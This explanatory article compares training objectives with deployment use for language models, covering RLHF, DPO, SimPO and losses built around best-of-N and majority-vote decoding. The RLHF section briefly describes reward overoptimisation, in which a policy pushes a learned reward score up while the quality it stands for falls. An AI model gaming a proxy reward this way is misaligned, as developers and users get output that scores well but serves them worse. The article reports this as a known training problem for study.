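# Should a language model be trained on the objective it is deployed with?

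## What it means for training to match deployment

A large language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise or lower another number called the training objective. They then deploy the model, and people and other programs send it prompts and use the text it returns. Choosing a training objective is a separate decision from choosing how to use the model, and researchers disagree about how closely the objective should match the use.

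Training on mathematics problems can fail to match deployment when the deployed model gets many attempts at each problem. Ordinary fine-tuning makes the correct answer to each problem more probable, which suits a model that will answer once. But a developer with spare computing power may use best-of-N sampling with N = 64, which means drawing 64 answers to the same problem and using a checker to pick the best. If the checker recognises every correct answer, the system succeeds whenever at least one of the 64 is right, and the probability of that is called pass@64. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on a standard set of such problems, once in the ordinary way and once for 64 draws. The ordinary version solved 15.8% of the test problems with one answer and 59.8% with 64. The version trained for 64 draws solved 13.5% with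 one answer and 67.6% with 64. The standard errors are about 1.6 points at one draw and 2.2 at 64, so the loss on single answers could be noise, but the gain of nearly eight points at 64 is less likely to be.

If a single answer is correct with probability $p$, at least one of $N$ independent answers is correct with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. On a problem where $p$ is already 0.5, 64 answers almost certainly include a correct one, so raising $p$ to 0.9 makes practically no difference. On a hard problem, raising $p$ from 0.01 to 0.03 increases the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 from 47% to 86%. Ordinary training keeps working to raise $p$ on both kinds of problem.

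Fine-tuning can improve a model's accuracy with one answer while making it worse when it gets many attempts. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12,000 problems and tested it after each of four passes through the data. Accuracy with one answer rose from 4.4% to 7.4%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 65.2% to 44.5%. They attribute the fall to overconfidence and explain it with a test of two problems. Suppose one model is certain of both its answers, but only one is right. It scores 50% no matter how many attempts it gets. A second model gives the correct answer to each problem a probability of 0.1. It scores 10% with one attempt, but it overtakes the first model at seven attempts and almost never fails with 64.

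Both papers respond by writing the deployment procedure into the training objective. This is one application of the matching principle, the broader claim that a training objective should mirror the quantity, procedure or conditions used at deployment. Its defenders sometimes qualify it. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training for the deployment procedure is "typically helpful", but that training for average single-answer performance remains a strong baseline where the two goals largely agree.

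### How developers train a language model

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response consisting of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_m$, and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. The model gives a probability for each possible next token in view of everything before it, and the probability of a whole response is the product of these:

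$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})$$

Here $y_{<j}$ is the prefix, the tokens before the $j$-th. The distribution $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation.

Training begins with pretraining on a large body of text. Llama 3 was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano et al., 2026). The objective is the next-token loss, the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(x_j\mid x_{<j})$ over the tokens of the corpus. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the actual next token.

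A pretrained model has been trained to continue text, not to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a strong model, after pretraining alone. Given the beginning of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model names George W. Bush, then runs on through the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. All of this is plausible web text, which is what the pretraining objective rewarded.

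In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, people write good responses to a set of prompts, and the developer minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ averaged over these demonstrations. The formula is essentially the same as in pretraining, but the data are different. Zeng and colleagues explain that this amounts to imitating an expert from a fixed record of the expert's behaviour, so the learner cannot try actions and observe their results.

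Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds judgements about the model's own responses. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with a team of about 40 contractors as labellers. Their procedure had three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, with about 13,000 training prompts.
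2. Training a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. For each of some 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine responses, and the reward model learned to predict which of any two they would prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses to a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the parameters to raise the scores. No human labels enter at this stage.

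Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Most later methods keep some version of this recipe, but it is now only part of post-training. Lambert (November 2026 edition) places RLHF alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

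### From comparisons to a loss

Labellers supply comparisons, and reinforcement learning needs scores. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has some underlying reward $r(x,y)$, and that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is better than, in the labeller's judgement". The probability is 50% when the two rewards are equal, 73% with a lead of 1, and 88% with a lead of 2. The formula follows from assuming that labellers perceive each reward with random noise drawn from a Gumbel distribution and choose whichever response looks better. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change it.

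These assumptions about people fail in known ways. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points to cycles, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different feature decides each comparison, and to labellers who want different things. A single reward for each response cannot represent either.

To fit a reward model $r_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$, the developer collects a set $\mathcal{D}$ of triples $(x,y_w,y_l)$, each a prompt with its preferred response $y_w$ and its rejected response $y_l$, and minimises the average of $-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$. The third stage of RLHF then looks for the policy that maximises

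$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses to prompts from the data. In the second, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, usually the result of supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses from the policy (and, in the full objective, over prompts). It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit overoptimisation, in which the measured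 reward keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure falls. This can happen because a reward model is reliable only on responses like those it was trained on, and an unrestrained policy will start to produce different ones.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known fact about this objective, that its best policy has an exact form. For any reward $r$ it is

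$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is thus the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. Suppose there are only two possible responses, A with reward 0 and B with reward 1, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With $\beta=1$ the best policy gives about 0.60 to A and 0.40 to B. With $\beta=0.25$, a much weaker penalty, B gets 0.93.

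Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response, which is hopeless for real text. The DPO derivation gets round this by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is the quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown best policy. This is the implicit reward, the score that the loss assigns to a response from the policy's own probabilities. The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with $\hat r_\theta$ put in place of $r_\phi$. For a single triple it is

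$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

and the developer minimises its average over $\mathcal{D}$, with no separate reward model. Training with DPO raises the implicit reward of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, and each pair counts for more the more wrongly the current policy orders it. The developer needs no reinforcement learning, and no sampling from the model while it trains.

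In theory, DPO and RLHF share an optimum, but they may approach it differently or fail to reach it. Raheja and Pochhi note that in DPO the KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution, whereas PPO applies the KL penalty throughout training. They give this as a reason DPO overfits more easily.

### Four things that can match

Talk of "matching deployment" runs together at least four things, and a method can match in one respect while failing to match in another.

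The scored quantity is the number that the training loss compares or maximises. In DPO this is the implicit reward, which depends on the ratio between the probabilities that the policy $\pi_\theta$ and the reference model assign to a response. At deployment, text comes from $\pi_\theta$ alone. This difference can matter, as the example of responses A and B shows. With $\beta=1$, the best policy has an implicit reward exactly 1 higher for B than for A, as it should, but it still produces A more often because the reference model favoured A so heavily. Whether this is a defect is open to dispute, since the policy is the exact solution to the problem that the developer posed. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) regard it as a defect, and in *SimPO* they replace the implicit reward with the policy's own average log-probability per token.

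The decoding procedure is how a developer obtains outputs from the policy, such as one sample, best-of-N, or a majority vote over many samples. Ousherovitch and Tewari treat it as an operator that turns the policy's distribution over answers into the distribution users see. What is worth learning depends on the procedure. In a majority vote, for instance, a correct answer with probability 0.35 will probably win if its strongest rival has probability 0.1, so further training on that problem adds little, even though a loss for single answers would still be large.

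Training can also match deployment in the inputs and prefixes the model trains on, and inputs are the simpler case. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, and compared the resulting models with a supervised baseline trained on demonstrations for the kind of prompts their customers sent. On customers' prompts, labellers preferred the FLAN and T0 models to the baseline less than 30% of the time. Such collections favour classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests. The reference answers also differed in style, so the choice of prompts may not explain the whole gap.

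A mismatch in prefixes is harder to notice. During supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts each token of a response after a prefix that a human wrote. At deployment, it continues a prefix that it wrote itself, including any mistakes. Reinforcement learning removes this difference because the policy trains on responses it generates. Basic DPO and SimPO do not remove it because both learn from a stored set of responses, although SimPO does bring the scored quantity closer to the one used at deployment.

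Finally, training and deployment can differ in configuration, meaning the prompt or other setting under which the model runs. A developer might train the model without standing instructions, then deploy it with a paragraph of them at the start of every conversation. The developer might also use a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activations to shift its behaviour, in training, in deployment or in both.

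### The objective and the aim

A developer can compute or specify all of these, including pass@64 under a given checker, a reward model's score and a log-probability. But no formula states the developer's real aim, such as an assistant that is useful to people and does not mislead them. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) give the example of humour in *RLHF Deciphered*. A user may want funny responses, but nobody can write down criteria for what makes a response funny. They use the term "objective mismatch" for the gap between next-token training and what users want. Training on the user's objective directly would close this gap, but they argue that this is impossible for many tasks.

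RLHF trains a model on a substitute for the deployment objective, and the InstructGPT work gives some idea of how much the two differ. The labellers had not written the users' prompts and had to guess what those users meant. They agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by labellers outside their training data. The labellers' priorities also changed, from helpfulness when they produced training data to truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the learned reward as a proxy that the algorithm then treats "as if it were the objective". *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) makes a related criticism of engineers who take a rising reward score as a sign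 that the model is improving, although nobody has shown that the score tracks performance in later use.

The loss can mislead in the same way. Ouyang and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning for 16 passes through the data. Loss on held-out demonstrations was getting worse after the first pass, which is normally a reason to stop, but human ratings of the responses kept improving with further training.

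Matching can close the gap between the training objective and the quantity used in deployment, but not the gap between that quantity and what the developer wants. The second gap varies greatly by task. It is small for mathematics problems with a reliable checker, since the developer wants correct answers and the checker detects them. It may be large for open-ended advice, where a closer match could simply make the model better at optimizing for the wrong score.

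Researchers have taken three positions on whether training should match deployment. One is that training should optimise the same quantity or procedure that deployment relies on. Another is that it should optimise a surrogate objective, which differs from the goal but is chosen because optimising it serves the goal. The third is that training should differ from deployment on purpose. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), for example, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues fine-tuned models under prompts that asked for bad behaviour, so that the models would learn less of it, and then ran them without those prompts.

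## The case for matching the score: SimPO against DPO

The first position is easiest to state for preference training, where DPO's implicit reward depends on a reference model that isn't used at deployment. Meng and colleagues argue that training should score responses by a quantity the policy can compute without another model. Their method, SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), keeps the general form of DPO's loss but changes the reward and subtracts a constant.

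### A right reward order and a wrong likelihood order

For example, a prompt might have two responses of equal length, with the reference model giving the preferred one a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.10. Real responses have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter here. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, and training changes its probabilities to 0.02 and 0.05.

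| Response | Reference model | Policy after training | Ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 | $+0.69\beta$ |
| Rejected | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | $-0.69\beta$ |

DPO's reward now ranks the two responses correctly. But users interact only with the policy, which is still 2.5 times as likely to produce the rejected response as the preferred one.

A defender of DPO could reply that training has simply stopped too early. The DPO loss never reaches zero, so it keeps pushing the two probabilities in the right direction, and eventually the order should flip. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, worked out when that happens. Let $c=\log\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\big)$, which measures how strongly the reference model favours the wrong response, and let $c_\theta$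 be the same quantity for the policy. The preferred response then leads on implicit reward by

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)=\beta\,(c-c_\theta)$$

When the policy assigns the two responses equal probability, $c_\theta$ is zero and the lead is $\beta c$. The policy therefore ranks the two responses in the right order if and only if its loss on the pair is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$.

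In the example, with $\beta=0.1$, the loss starts at 0.693 and has fallen to 0.626, close to the 0.585 at which the order flips. The order is much harder to correct for long responses because small differences per token add up. If the reference model favours the wrong response by half a unit of log-probability per token over 100 tokens, then $c=50$ and the loss has to fall below 0.007. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. When the loss on held-out pairs was at its lowest, which is the usual point to stop, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ordered wrongly. The pairs that were hard to correct were substantially longer than the easy ones.

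The fault does not lie mainly in the solution DPO is aiming for. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers $y_w$, the ideal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The reference model's preference remains a factor in the trained model's preference, so a pair can stay in the wrong order even after perfect training. With $\beta=1$, more than 91% of raters would have to agree to overcome the tenfold handicap in the example, but with $\beta=0.1$, 56% is enough. Chen and colleagues compared this ideal with what four public preference-trained models had learned. Ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher likelihood, was 53% or 54% after adjusting for length. Perfect training would have given between 73% and 98%,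 taking the median over a range of values of $\beta$. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from real training stopping far from the optimum, and the argument against DPO is stronger in practice than in theory.

Kyunghyun Cho, a co-author of that study, analysed the problem in *Continued musing on DPO* with a hinge loss, a simplified version of DPO's loss that falls to zero as soon as a pair meets its target. If the reference model ranks a pair wrongly, the policy only has to favour the preferred response very slightly more than the reference model did. If the reference model ranks the pair correctly, the policy must do so by at least as large a margin. Learning then comes mostly from pairs the reference model already ranked correctly. The hinge loss overstates the problem for DPO itself, whose loss shrinks gradually and never reaches zero, but Pythia's results look much the same. Cho had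 a "nagging feeling" that DPO owed its success to luck, tuning and randomness rather than its stated rationale.

Meng and colleagues checked how often their own DPO model gave the preferred response a higher likelihood than the rejected one, measuring likelihood as average log-probability per token. They used the pairs the model had trained on, which came from UltraFeedback, a public set of about 61,000 comparisons. The model ordered only about half of the pairs correctly, which is close to chance. Even among the pairs that DPO's reward ordered correctly, almost half had the likelihoods in the wrong order.

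The mismatch is therefore common, but it could be harmless. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality. In their runs, ranking accuracy and win rate (the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response) rose together while the policy stayed near the reference model. Further away, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. Meng and colleagues, who introduced the idea, only "hypothesize" that the discrepancy between training and generation may hurt performance, and they note that a more rigorous theoretical analysis is still missing.

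### Building the SimPO loss

The Bradley-Terry loss works with any reward, so the obvious way to remove the reference model is to use $\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ as the reward. This is the policy's log-probability of the whole response, summed over tokens and scaled by $\beta$.

Summing log-probabilities fails because of length. Every token's log-probability is zero or negative, so a longer response tends to have a lower sum. Suppose the preferred response has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, and the rejected response has 50 tokens, each with probability 0.4. The sums are −69.3 and −45.8, so the preferred response scores lower even though each of its tokens is more probable. To reverse the order without changing the rejected response's probabilities, training would have to raise the probability of every preferred token from 0.5 to more than 0.63. Meng and colleagues warn that inflating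 the probabilities of long responses in this way can make the model's output degenerate. When the preferred response is the shorter one, its sum is often higher already, so the loss gives the model little to learn from.

They divide by the number of tokens, $|y|$, to get a length-normalised reward:

$$r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y)=\beta\cdot\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

The two averages in the example are −0.69 and −0.92, so the preferred response is ahead without any inflation. This average was already commonly used to rank candidates in beam search, a decoding method that keeps several partial outputs and extends the most promising, and in multiple-choice tests of language models. Meng and colleagues describe it as approximately the quantity that guides generation, but Chen and colleagues point out that it is unclear how one would sample from a length-normalised likelihood.

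In DPO, the constant $\beta$ comes from the strength of the KL penalty, while in SimPO it only sets the scale of the reward. Averages differ by much less than sums, so $\beta$ has to be larger in SimPO. The SimPO experiments mostly used values of 2.0 to 2.5, compared with a search range of 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO.

The last ingredient is a target margin, a positive number $\gamma$ that the preferred response's reward should lead by. Subtracting it inside the loss gives SimPO's loss for one triple:

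$$\ell_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

With $\beta=2$, the preferred response in the example leads by 0.45. Without a margin, the loss is 0.49. With a margin of $\gamma=1.6$, the value used for one of the Mistral models, the loss is 1.43 and the pair gets about twice the weight in the next update. The lead reaches 1.6 when the geometric mean of the preferred response's token probabilities is about 2.2 times that of the rejected response. The idea of a margin comes from classification, where a wider gap between two classes often helps a model generalise to new cases.

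DPO has an implicit margin too. $c$ and $c_\theta$ measure how strongly the reference model and the policy favour the rejected response, so the difference in implicit rewards, $\beta(c-c_\theta)$, is how strongly the policy favours the preferred response, $-\beta c_\theta$, minus a margin of $-\beta c$. This margin acts like $\gamma$, except that the reference model sets it separately for each pair. When the reference model wrongly favours the rejected response, $c$ is positive and the margin is negative. If the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.10, the margin is $-2.3\beta$, so the preferred response can have the higher implicit reward while the policy still considers it less likely. SimPO uses the same positive margin for every pair, and Cho reads it this way too.

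According to *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), SimPO's advantage is that its reward ranks responses in the same order as their likelihood at generation. This is true by construction if likelihood means the average per token, but it may not hold for the total likelihood of responses of different lengths. In the example with 100 and 50 tokens, SimPO ranks the responses correctly, but the policy still gives the shorter, rejected response a far higher total probability.

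A long response can dominate DPO's updates because it contributes more tokens, while SimPO divides each response's contribution by its length. SimPO also has no term that holds the policy near the reference model. Meng and colleagues rely instead on a small learning rate, varied data and large models' tendency to retain what they know. They measured a reasonably small KL divergence in practice, but accept that without explicit regularisation a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

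### The 2024 experiments

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO and seven other methods on two small open models, Mistral (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). They trained each in two ways. In the Base setups, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on UltraChat, a public set of conversations, and then did preference training on UltraFeedback. In the Instruct setups, they started with the developers' own instruction-tuned model, sampled five new responses from it for each UltraFeedback prompt, and used a separate scoring model, PairRM, to choose the best and worst as a pair. The Instruct models therefore trained on text much closer to their own output.

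The comparison relied mostly on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges each response against GPT-4 Turbo's own answer. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems. GPT-4 Turbo is again the judge, but it compares each response with one from an older version of GPT-4, and the win rate is not adjusted for length. The models generated their responses by random sampling on AlpacaEval 2 and by greedy decoding on Arena-Hard, which means always taking the most probable next token.

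| Setup | AlpacaEval 2: before | DPO | SimPO | Arena-Hard: before | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 8.4 | 15.1 | 21.5 | 1.3 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 12.6 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3-Base | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 22.3 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

The figures are win rates in per cent, length-controlled for AlpacaEval 2, and "before" means before preference training. SimPO beat DPO in all eight comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2 it also beat the best of the other methods in every setup, by 3.6 to 4.8 points. Its smallest lead over DPO was 1.2 points, on Arena-Hard for Llama-3-Instruct, where the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap substantially. They do not for Mistral-Base, where SimPO led by 6.2 points on the same benchmark. A third benchmark, MT-Bench, has only 80 questions and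 barely separated the methods.

Tuning could account for some of the lead. Meng and colleagues searched the same four learning rates for every method, but they also tried twelve combinations of SimPO's two other settings and three values of DPO's one. Still, two other groups later found a similar gap on Mistral-Base. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) got 12.9 for DPO and 20.0 for SimPO in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, and Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) got 15.1 and 21.8 in *IRPO*.

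The gains were in chat, and mathematics scores often fell. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3-Instruct fell from 68.7% to 49.8% after DPO and 50.7% after SimPO. Llama-3-Base fell more after SimPO, from 46.3% to 31.5%, than after DPO, which left it at 38.7%. The learning rate made a large difference. In later SimPO training of Llama-3-Instruct, tested without worked examples in the prompt, the highest rate raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 26.0 to 53.7 but lowered the mathematics score from 78.5% to 57.4%. The lowest rate raised the AlpacaEval 2 score only to 38.8 and left the mathematics score almost unchanged.

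Better preference data narrowed the gap between the two methods. When Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with a stronger scoring model, DPO and SimPO tied on AlpacaEval 2's raw win rate at 47.5%. SimPO still led on the length-controlled win rate, 53.7% to 48.2%, because its responses were shorter. They also used the stronger scoring model to train Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. DPO raised its length-controlled score from 51.1% to 67.8% and SimPO raised it to 72.4%, but the two were nearly tied on Arena-Hard, at 58.9% and 59.1%. Training with SimPO also moved Gemma 2 from 36th to 25th on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and in September 2024 it was the highest-ranked model with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

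Newer models have long since surpassed both the small models in these experiments and the GPT-4 versions that judged them. The scores are still useful for comparing one loss with another under the same conditions.

### Taking the loss apart

SimPO drops DPO's reference model, divides the log-probability of a response by its length, and adds a margin. In experiments on the Mistral models, Meng and colleagues removed the length division and the margin one at a time.

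| Loss | Mistral-Base: AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Mistral-Instruct: AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 21.0 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 9.4 | 19.1 | 16.3 |
| SimPO without a margin | 16.8 | 11.7 | 30.9 | 20.5 |

Without length normalisation, SimPO did worse than DPO in three of the four columns and tied in the other. This version also has no reference model, so removing the reference model was not enough to improve on DPO. Its outputs contained long, repetitive passages. It also tended to give longer responses a higher average log-probability, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between the two, compared with 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. When the preferred response in a training pair was the shorter one, it tended to receive the lower average.

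Removing the margin did less harm, though how much depended on the setup. SimPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.7 on Mistral-Base, but only from 5.3 to 4.1 on Mistral-Instruct, perhaps because the margin there was just 0.3 to begin with, compared with 1.6 on Mistral-Base. This is awkward for the matching argument, because most of SimPO's lead on Mistral-Base, its largest on AlpacaEval 2, depended on a margin that has no counterpart at deployment.

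Meng and colleagues also used the margin, $\gamma$, to test whether ranking responses more accurately by reward makes a better model. As they raised $\gamma$, SimPO ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose at first and then fell. SimPO's reward ranks responses by average likelihood, so past some point the model's likelihoods ranked more pairs correctly even as the responses it wrote got worse.

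RRHF, an earlier method, provides a rougher test. It also compares average log-probabilities without a reference model, but it scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four setups. Unlike SimPO, it has no margin and adds a supervised fine-tuning term that raises the likelihood of preferred responses. That term may partly explain RRHF's lower scores. When Meng and colleagues added a similar one to SimPO, the score for Llama-3-Instruct fell from 53.7 to 41.4.

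Xiao and colleagues accept the general complaint about DPO but argue that SimPO has its own mismatch. Both losses score a complete response and weight every token equally, but a deployed model writes from left to right, so a bad opening can spoil the rest. In their example, a prompt asks how solar panels work, and the rejected answer begins by saying that the cells "discharge mystical energy". A loss can separate the full preferred and rejected answers by a wide margin while hardly separating their first few words, which determine which answer the model goes on to write.

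## The case for matching the decoding procedure

DPO and SimPO both score one response at a time, which suits a model that will answer once. Many deployed systems sample several responses and use a checker, a reward model or a vote to select one. Under the matching principle, training for these systems should aim to improve the selected response rather than the average quality of all the sampled responses.

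### Why the best model for one attempt may not be best for many

On a single problem, making the correct answer more likely helps however many attempts the model gets. Training for one attempt conflicts with training for several when the model can't distinguish the correct answer from incorrect ones.

Suppose that for some type of problem, a model can narrow the answer to two candidates, A and B, and A is right 60% of the time. With one attempt, the best policy is always to answer A, which succeeds 60% of the time. More attempts don't improve this policy because they all return A. With two attempts, it is better to answer A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, which succeeds 76% of the time. With 64 attempts, the best split is almost exactly even, and success is practically certain.

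Chen and colleagues, who documented the fall in pass@256 in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning*, proved a general version of this. If a model's confidence roughly tracks its accuracy, the best policy for $N$ attempts keeps its highest confidence below a ceiling that falls as $N$ grows. Ordinary fine-tuning does not impose this ceiling. During training, their Llama-3-8B model gave increasing probability to its greedy answer, although only a small share of its most confident answers were correct.

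Easy problems seem to cause much of this. Near the end of the first pass, training on problems from the two lowest difficulty levels no longer improved the chance of success over many attempts, and problems from the lowest level lowered it.

### Turning the procedure into a loss

In symbols, the operator that Ousherovitch and Tewari use to describe a decoding procedure is

$$\tilde\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)=\mathcal{T}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x),N\big)$$

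Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives to the correct answer, and $\tilde p$ the probability that the whole system returns it. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning minimises $-\log p$, whereas Compute Aligned Training minimises $-\log\tilde p$.

For pass@N, $\tilde p=1-(1-p)^N$, and its derivative with respect to $p$ is $N(1-p)^{N-1}$. Since $\nabla_\theta p=p\,\nabla_\theta\log p$, the chain rule gives

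$$\nabla_\theta(-\log\tilde p)=\underbrace{\frac{Np(1-p)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^N}}_{w(p,N)}\;\nabla_\theta(-\log p)$$

The last factor is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient, so training for $N$ attempts multiplies each problem's usual gradient by the weight $w(p,N)$. This needs no extra sampling, because fine-tuning already computes $p$. When $N=1$, the weight is 1 and the method reduces to ordinary training. Chen and colleagues had already proposed this loss as Direct Coverage Optimization, and Compute Aligned Training extends the idea to other procedures and to reinforcement learning.

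In reinforcement learning, the aim is to maximise the success rate $\tilde p$ itself, not its logarithm. The weight is then just the derivative, $N(1-p)^{N-1}$. The two weights behave very differently on hard problems, as they do here for $N=64$:

| $p$ | Chance of a correct answer in 64 | Fine-tuning weight | Reinforcement learning weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6% | 0.97 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 47% | 0.72 | 34 |
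| 0.03 | 86% | 0.33 | 9.4 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | practically 100% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Both weights are close to zero for problems that 64 attempts will almost certainly solve. But the fine-tuning weight never exceeds 1, while the reinforcement learning weight can reach 64, so a few very hard problems can dominate a reinforcement learning update and make training unstable.

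A majority vote is harder to write down, because the correct answer wins if it gets more votes than any rival, and that depends on how the wrong answers are spread. Ousherovitch and Tewari replace this condition with a fixed threshold of at least $k$ votes out of $N$. If $V$ is the number of votes that the correct answer gets, the fine-tuning weight becomes

$$w_{\mathrm{maj}}=k\cdot\frac{\Pr(V=k)}{\Pr(V\ge k)}$$

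Each of the $N$ responses is correct with probability $p$, so both probabilities come from the binomial distribution. With three votes and a threshold of two, the formula simplifies to $6(1-p)/(3-2p)$. The weight is close to 2 when $p$ is near 0, 1.5 at $p=0.5$ and 0.5 at $p=0.9$. In general, it is near $k$ for small $p$ and falls towards zero as the correct answer becomes sure to win.

The pass@N weight is exact, but the majority-vote weight is an approximation. Besides assuming a fixed threshold, its formula ignores that other answers lose probability when the correct answer gains it. In a check on 81 problems with eight votes, this omission overstated the benefit of raising $p$ by 24% on average.

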